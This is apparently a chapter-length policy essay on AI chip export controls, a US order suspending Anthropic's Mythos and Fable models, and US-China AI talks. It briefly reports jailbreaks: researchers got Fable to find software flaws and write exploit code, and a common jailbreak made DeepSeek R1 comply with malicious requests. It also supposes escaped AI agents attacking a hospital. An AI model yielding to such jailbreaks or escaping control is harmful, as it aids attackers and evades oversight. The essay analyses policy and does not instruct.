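Control over advanced chips gives the United States and a few other democracies some power to delay a Chinese model, because frontier developers everywhere need these chips and only a handful of companies can make them. Testing can show that a Chinese model is dangerous, but it gives other governments no power to delay it. The US government has also begun to restrict who may use American models.

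### Where the chips come from

Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each AI chip also needs very fast memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. American firms are strongest in design and in some of the manufacturing equipment. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes that equipment as one of the few areas where American firms do advanced manufacturing themselves.

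ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The Dutch government licensed one sale in 2018, but after American pressure it let the licence lapse the next year. Chinese chipmakers can print fairly fine circuits with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slow and spoils more chips. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict what other equipment China can buy.

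American licence rules also reach chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington can require a licence for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia, because American technology helped make it. TSMC obeys partly because it could otherwise lose that technology. The first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered China. A year later the United States extended some of them to countries including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), after finding that Chinese organisations were getting restricted items through third countries, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors* (2023) explains.

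The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

### Four decisions about who may buy

President Biden's government published the AI diffusion rule a week before he left office in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips (a total processing performance of about 790 million) by the end of 2027, and more if its data centres met American security standards.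 The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments protested the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. That same week, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had been in the middle tier, and announced large AI projects in both. In November the Commerce Department allowed a state-backed company in each country, Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the UAE, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. Both governments had also promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars or more in the United States.

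Policy towards China itself changed direction twice in 2025. In April Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed that decision. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which does nearly seven times as many operations per second as the H20, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that licensing for these sales began in January 2026, just as Congress was considering tighter limits on renting chips. The institute thought these steps sent mixed signals about US aims.

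Chinese companies could rent access to chips they couldn't import. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips legally, and engineers in Hangzhou could use them over the internet. According to Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, American law did not treat this as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the government control such access.

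On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted chip sales in order to control how buyers rent out the chips. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the government will presume that the seller knew if the data centre won't give enough information about its customers. The rule also covers a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

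The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals the peak computing power of about 750 H100s. At 40% of that peak, those chips would do about 7.8 × 10^23 operations in a month. Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so a Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could repeat that run in a little over four months. It couldn't train a much larger model in a reasonable time, and it couldn't avoid the limit by using several linked data centres, because the rule counts them as one.

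The same rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the department thinks are unusually likely to let chips reach China. Officials will review each application separately, considering how well the destination country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials, according to ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. Shipments to the UAE also need licences, except for deals among companies that Washington has already approved.

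### Values, alliance or trade

| Decision | States concerned | How they are governed | American policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | 18 close allies | All democracies | Almost free trade |
| | Most other countries | Democracies and autocracies | A cap for each country |
| Gulf agreements, 2025 | Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Closed autocracies | Large sales of the newest chips to chosen companies |
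| H200 sales, January 2026 | China | Closed autocracy | Licensed sales of an older chip |
| Rule of November 2026 | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | From Brazil, a democracy, to Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959 | Licences, except for American companies |

Democratic values explain little about these controls. The diffusion rule came closest to following them, since every country in its top tier was a democracy. But India, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil were in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia, so being a democracy wasn't enough. The top tier is better described as a list of close allies and suppliers that happened to be democratic.

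The later decisions do not seem to favour democracies. A Brazilian company now needs a licence for chips that an approved Emirati company can buy without one. Investment and diplomacy probably explain the Gulf agreements, and the 25% payment suggests that money mattered in the H200 decision. The November rule mainly reflects a fear of smuggling. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its AI chips from abroad* (2026), an earlier report of the rule's contents had Norway on the list. Norway scores near the top of democracy indexes, so if that report was right, officials were considering where chips might end up, regardless of a country's form of government.

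This is defensible, because a government that wants to keep chips from the Chinese army needs to know whether customs officers in a third country will stop a fraudulent shipment. It can learn little about that from whether the country holds free elections. But the exemption for American companies is harder to explain by smuggling alone. If an American company and a Malaysian company ran data centres in Malaysia for the same customers, only the Malaysian company would need a licence. Washington can supervise and punish American owners more easily, which is a fair reason to treat them differently. The exemption also gives them a commercial advantage in five countries whose voters had no say in the rule.

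Amodei's proposed coalition would share chips freely among democracies. Actual policy has moved the other way, so a country like Brazil or Indonesia now has less reason to believe that strengthening its democratic institutions would get it more chips.

### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate. It already refused customers in China, but some had continued to use Claude through foreign subsidiaries. The new rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places Anthropic doesn't serve, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

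Anthropic justified its restrictions by arguing that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that such companies might distil its models or build tools for those governments' armies. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) refers to "authoritarian regions like China", but Anthropic applies its concern about authoritarian governments selectively. Two days before the announcement, it had named the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, another autocracy, among its new investors. The two decisions are compatible, because a minority investor has less power over a company than a majority owner does, but they suggest that Anthropic was more concerned about rivals of the United States than about autocracies in general.

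An ownership test is easy to apply but fairly crude. A German hospital supplier that a Chinese group bought last year would lose access even if its staff had never met anyone from the new parent company. A Chinese laboratory that opened an account through an unrelated firm in Singapore would pass the test, at least until Anthropic discovered the connection.

### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

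On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for cyberdefence, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

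According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

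The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could do the same. In its tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the code. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk, and an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used Kimi. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government didn't publish its evidence.

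Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it as a supplier, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Nothing shows that this dispute caused the order, but the government gave few reasons for it, so outsiders can't easily rule that out.

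The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, use Mythos again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

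The June order treated British civilians the same as Chinese army officers. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, pointed out that British customers had lost access and raised the question of technological sovereignty. Semafor reported that European officials were also frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions. The order showed that the United States could cut off other democracies without notice, and a coalition of democracies could hardly work if its strongest member could do that.

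Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, took the episode as a sign that the United States lacks a consistent framework for such decisions. The November rule did not create one. It removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights, which the government had never enforced, so another suspension would probably also come by letter.

### Whether chip controls slow China's developers

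In his 2025 study *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the chips made by Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his account, Huawei was improving, but Nvidia was improving faster and making far more chips. McGuire worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and wants the controls to continue. Nvidia has the opposite interest because the controls reduce its sales, and its executives have tended to describe Huawei as a strong competitor that will take any market Nvidia has to leave. Outsiders have to estimate Huawei's production from scattered evidence, so both sides have room to choose convenient figures. But even if Huawei's computing power were several times what McGuire estimated, it would still be well below Nvidia's.

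Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. David Feith, who worked on technology policy in both Trump administrations, told the Senate in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also called the ban their main constraint (Feith, in *AI and the American Dream*). These statements are fairly good evidence of a shortage, because they encourage Washington to keep controls that the speakers don't want. But executives also have other reasons to complain, such as explaining slow progress to investors.

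A large shortage of chips can still produce a fairly small delay. Suppose the best developers use four times as much compute each year, and better methods triple what they get from each unit of it. The effective compute behind the best models then grows twelvefold a year. A rival that knows the same methods but has only 1/k of the compute is behind by

lag in months = 12 × ln k / ln 12

With a tenth of the compute, the rival is about 11 months behind, and with a fifth, it is about eight months behind. Each time it doubles its compute, the lag shrinks by a little over three months. Epoch AI's figure of a seven-month average lag would correspond to nearly a quarter of the compute. This model is rough, but it suggests that Chinese developers have had far more compute than Huawei's chips alone could provide. They bought Nvidia chips before the controls took effect and have since found ways around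 the controls.

The chip shortage probably does more to limit how many people can use a model than how good the model is. Every answer takes computing time, so a laboratory can train a very good model and then be unable to serve its customers, as happened to Moonshot with Kimi K3.

### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling leaves no public records, and regulators can't tell from it whether smuggled chips are a minor problem or a large part of China's supply.

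The best-known current case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia. According to The Tech Portal, it spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia's chips over two years, which would buy 120,000 to 160,000 chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several federal agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of companies suspected of smuggling American technology to China, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

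Chinese companies had less need to smuggle chips while they could rent them legally in Southeast Asia. Days before the November rule appeared, Reuters reported that they were hurrying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres. The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so it is not yet known how much computing power Chinese companies will lose.

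Distillation gets round the controls in a different way, by letting a developer benefit from computing that someone else has done. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese company MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. So distillation on this scale can't replace the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. It can help much more later, when developers teach the model to reason, write programs and use tools, because a small number of good examples can improve a model a lot at that stage.

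Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and the company would gain from rules against distillation. If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, the figures show how much the three companies took, but not how much the Chinese models improved as a result. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the exchanges.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

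Critics say the controls force China to build chips it would otherwise have bought. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says China has responded with "an all-out effort" to develop its own chips and end its dependence on foreign suppliers. The paper supports keeping the most advanced technology from China but argues that restrictions alone aren't enough.

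The critics are right that the controls send customers to Chinese chipmakers. Before 2022, Alibaba had little reason to buy Chinese AI chips because Nvidia's were better. Now it has to buy them, and its orders pay for Huawei's research while its engineers find faults in the chips and write software for them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in a 2024 study, cited by the Asia Society, that the controls also take revenue from American companies that make chipmaking equipment.

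China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority in its 2015 industrial plan. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged technology companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell them. A government that discourages legal imports would presumably have supported Huawei without the controls, though perhaps more slowly. Chinese chipmakers benefit from the policy of self-reliance, so their praise for it is no better evidence than Nvidia's warnings.

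Early judgments on both sides have proved unreliable. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from the Cold War controls on trade with the Soviet bloc, collects press descriptions of the measures against Huawei, including "lethal blow" and "crippled". Huawei now makes China's leading AI chips. CNAS's *Did the U.S. Just Lose Its AI Advantage to China?* (2026) reports that trade in AI-related computing hardware grew by over 56% in the first half of 2026 and helped China reach record exports of chips and electronics. That could mean the controls are failing, or only that demand for hardware has risen worldwide. China can export large numbers of ordinary chips and still be unable to make enough of the chips used to train frontier models.

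The controls have probably slowed Chinese frontier developers by some months and strengthened Chinese chipmakers over the longer term. That trade-off is good for the United States if frontier AI matters most in the next three to five years, as Amodei believes, but it may be bad if the competition lasts twenty years.

### Slowing a rival and making it safer

Chip controls limit how much computing a developer can do, whatever the purpose. A laboratory in Hangzhou with 20,000 chips can use them for a weather model or for one that helps people make pathogens. DeepSeek trained R1 while the controls were in force, but the shortage did not make its developers more careful. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the updated version complied with nearly every malicious request.

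Chip controls may have made Chinese models less safe. Safety tests need chips and engineers, and a company short of both will be tempted to use them for its next model instead. A developer that can't serve all its customers also has a stronger reason to publish its weights, so the controls may encourage the kind of release that regulators find hardest to deal with. The controls still give defenders some time by delaying Chinese models, but the delay doesn't change how those models are made.

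The United States could change that by offering to relax the controls in return for safety measures. None of the four chip decisions made this offer. Washington asked the Gulf companies for security and reporting, took a share of the H200 revenue, and will judge the five countries in the November rule partly by how well they enforce export controls. None of these sales depended on the buyer testing whether its models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

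The suspension of Fable came closest to such an exchange, since the government restored access after Anthropic improved its safeguards and promised earlier testing. But Anthropic is an American company that wanted to cooperate and would have lost a lot of money if it hadn't. Moonshot would have to consider whether Beijing would let it accept American conditions, and whether Washington would honor the deal after reversing its policy on the H20 twice.

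Renting out chips would suit such a bargain better than selling them. If Moonshot bought H200s on condition that it tested its models before publishing them, and then broke its promise, the United States couldn't take the chips back. But a data centre in Malaysia that rented Moonshot the same chips could cut off its access the next day. Washington has so far licensed sales of the H200 to China while tightening the rules on renting, which leaves it with less to withdraw if a developer breaks its word.

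## Agreements that include China

A deal that trades chips for safety tests needs China's consent, and so does any rule meant to bind every frontier developer. Governments have sought that consent in multilateral forums and in direct talks between the United States and China.

Britain made the first notable attempt at an agreement that included China when it invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Some British politicians objected, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. China sent a vice minister of science and technology and joined 27 other countries and the EU in a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration imposed no duties, so China gave up little by signing it. Still, the Chinese government had acknowledged in writing a danger that many people thought only Western researchers worried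 about. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

### What China proposes

A few weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China asserts that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups based on ideology. Beijing's hostility to Amodei's coalition in 2026 was consistent with this position, which it had held for almost three years.

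China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern development, including data, computing, energy, industrial uses and training for people in poorer countries. In the point on safety, China calls on governments to assess risks, sort AI systems by risk, test them, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. It wants countries to agree on technical standards through existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

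Officials in Nairobi and Washington could both accept nearly all of the plan, mainly because it demands little. It has no compute threshold, deadline or inspector. A laboratory in Hangzhou could publish the weights of a dangerous model without breaking any of the plan's terms. But the plan covers risk assessments and incident reports, as do California's law and the EU's, so it at least gives negotiators some subjects in common.

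At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Chinese officials wanted it to promote joint innovation, help poorer countries catch up and coordinate rules and standards. Under their 2025 outline, it would have no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a release. They left its voting rules for later talks with the countries that wanted to join.

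For Kenya, joining such an organisation would cost little and might bring training or computing time. The host would gain too, because the country that provides the building and much of the money usually has a lot of influence over the staff and agenda. The organisation's ability to improve safety would depend on whether the United States joined. Without the United States, members could coordinate rules for Chinese developers but would have no say over most other frontier developers.

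### What the UN bodies can decide

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, without a vote. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they publish a report that summarises existing research on what AI can do, its benefits and its risks. Their mandate requires them to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

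The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and its chairs write a summary of the discussion. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, so their mandate doesn't cover an automated drone army.

| Proposal or body | What it can do | What it has no power to do |
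|---|---|---|
| China's Action Plan | Suggest subjects for other governments to take up | Bind anyone, including China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | Train people and coordinate standards | Inspect developers or block a model |
| UN scientific panel | Assess published research each year | Test unreleased models or recommend particular laws |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring all governments together to discuss rules | Adopt binding rules |

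The panel may be the most useful of these for safety. Indonesia's health ministry has no laboratory that can judge whether a new model helps people make pathogens, and it has reason to distrust an assessment from either the United States or China. The panel's forty scientists, who come from many countries, could give it a more credible assessment. However, they work from published research, and much of the important evidence is in companies' private tests.

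The United States has already turned against the panel. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can still do its work because it doesn't need American permission to read research papers. American opposition would be a much bigger problem for a body that needed access to American laboratories.

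### Whether every government should have a seat

Open forums address Jordan Ryan's objection to a closed coalition, because countries such as Kenya would help write the rules from the start. Their rules could also cover more developers. A treaty that every major country joined would apply in Hangzhou and San Francisco, and in Abu Dhabi or Bangalore if developers there reached the frontier. Each government would have to write the rules into its own law, but a company could no longer avoid them by moving to another major country.

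American officials fear that China would use such forums to spread its own standards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In 2019, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and the camera maker Dahua were among those proposing such standards at the ITU. Poorer countries often adopt ITU standards as national policy because they have few specialists to write their own.

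Suppose China proposes a standard for street cameras that includes a field for each person's ethnicity. Any city that buys compliant cameras will be able to track a minority, even though the standard doesn't order the police to do so. Companies that already sell such cameras will have an advantage over those that don't. Democracies therefore have a good reason to send engineers to the meetings and vote against the field, since the proposal will face less opposition if they stay away. This objection has little force against a common test of whether AI models help people make biological weapons, because the test would be of no use to a police force.

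A related worry is free expression. China's domestic rules treat some political speech as a danger to public order, and a global rule against "harmful content" could give that view international backing. The UN convention against cybercrime shows how this might happen. Russia proposed it, and the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 in 2019 to begin drafting it, with most democracies opposed. Many of those democracies then joined the negotiations and got the list of crimes narrowed. The Assembly adopted the result without a vote in December 2024. Human rights groups still think it gives governments too much power to demand private data from one another, and the United States did not sign it at the ceremony in Hanoi in 2025. Democracies can therefore reduce the harm from a treaty that autocracies start over their objections if they take part in negotiating it.

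Equal votes for governments are also a poor substitute for equal votes for people. India has about 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, but each has one vote in the General Assembly. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, so governments that citizens could not freely remove would cast about half the votes. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, the worst of these governments have no legitimacy to give an international body. Under the all-affected principle, a dissident in Shanghai should have a say, which a Chinese official's vote doesn't give her.

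Neither the Chinese government nor a coalition of democracies gives ordinary people in China a vote on the rules for AI. But Chinese officials can order a laboratory in China to hold back a model, and the coalition can't. Other countries can negotiate with those officials for that reason alone, without pretending that they speak for everybody in China. It is therefore sensible to give China a full part in rules on pathogens and escaped models, but no vote on what people elsewhere may say.

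### The talks of 2026

The United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models, have also held direct talks. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but the talks then lapsed. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defended the decision on grounds of self-interest, arguing that the talks would help Washington understand China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

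Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting major AI incidents. Officials who also negotiate tariffs and farm purchases are a slightly odd choice to handle models that escape control. They meet often and can trade one concession for another, but a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

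Xi visited the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials have continued to say "artificial intelligence". The difference doesn't affect a conversation, but it could matter in a treaty, because software that recognises faces on street cameras, for example, is artificial intelligence but not superintelligence.

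*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to Chinese state media, suggests three subjects for the next round of talks. The two sides could define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could agree which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. They could also bring more countries into the discussion. The commentary quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California might build trust with China first while the federal government moved more slowly.

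In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel and said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. He didn't mention penalties for failing to report an incident. In Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, Gilad Abiri argued on 24 November that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

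United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it, so it isn't clear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

### What an incident channel could do

Suppose AI agents being tested in Hangzhou escape and break into the computers of a hospital in Ohio. American investigators trace the attack to China and suspect the Chinese army. If a Chinese official calls within the hour, explains what happened and names the laboratory, the American government can work with China to stop the agents instead of preparing to retaliate. Both sides benefit from that call even if they agree on nothing else, and it needs no inspectors.

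The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline is only useful if the other side answers, and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Each government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Virkkunen has said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and officials will usually find out later than the companies.

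A government may also prefer to keep quiet. If the escaped agents came from a secret military project, a warning would reveal the project. The Chinese commentary's proposed list of reportable incidents would help a little, because a government that kept quiet would then be breaking a specific promise. The other side could often discover the broken promise, since an attack on a foreign hospital leaves evidence on the hospital's computers.

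### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In his words, "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also says he didn't think competition between the two countries would affect the agreement. In the same interview, he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

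The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry didn't mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the military understanding into a written statement.

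| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | Bessent says both presidents agreed that humans must be involved | No mention of military limits |
| AI in general | Trump says the technology is "almost completely good" but needs watching | Xi says it must always remain under human control |
| Global rules | Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation" | The Foreign Ministry wants the UN to have a central role |

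The accounts are compatible, since human control of AI would include human control of weapons. But only the American account includes anything like a military commitment, and its source is a treasury secretary speaking on television. The closest written precedent is a narrower one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent also described the new understanding in two ways, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The broader version would require a person to approve each strike by each drone, while under the narrower one a general could approve an operation in the morning and let 500 drones choose their own targets until night. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would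 work.

A human can also be present without having much control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions. Liao also said that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. If a system proposes 600 targets an hour to one officer, she has six seconds for each, yet her government could truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

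Trump's rejection of "globalist" rules at the summit in Shenzhen doesn't rule out a deal with China. He seems to object mainly to international bodies that could limit American companies, and a promise between two presidents wouldn't create one. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation, an objection that would also apply to any agreement to slow development. Xinhua reports that on 28 September China's Foreign Ministry called for a central role for the UN but said in the same statement that it would continue to talk to the United States.

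### Counting missiles

The American and Soviet governments disagreed about elections, property, religion and the press when they signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in May 1972. One agreement froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped the number on submarines. The other limited defences against missiles.

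Each side checked the other with satellites, which could see large missile silos during the many months they took to build and submarines when they left port. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. They also set up a joint commission to discuss suspicions. Neither had to trust the other's courts or newspapers, or let inspectors into its bases.

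The agreement limited the number of missile launchers, which satellites could see. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the negotiators set no limit on those. Both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limits.

Satellites did catch one serious violation. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defence did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. Verification let the Americans plan for the radar before it was finished, even though it didn't force a quick confession.

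### Inspecting nuclear material

Washington and Moscow also worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament.

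The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise by keeping accounts of nuclear material. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with what they can weigh and measure, then put seals and cameras on the stores. They want to notice in time if a country diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. This works because a bomb needs material that is rare, hard to make and impossible to copy.

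At first the inspectors mainly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones they had inspected. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. Many countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

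Nine countries have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit their spread, although American security guarantees to countries such as Japan and West Germany helped too.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that rivals can cooperate on a rule that mostly restrains other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear states, and neither had to give up a weapon. A similar AI agreement might let American and Chinese companies keep their frontier models and forbid everyone else to build one. This would be easier to negotiate than a limit on the two leaders, but India would find it unfair for the same reason it refused to join the nuclear treaty. China did not join that treaty until 1992.

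### Why the biological protocol failed

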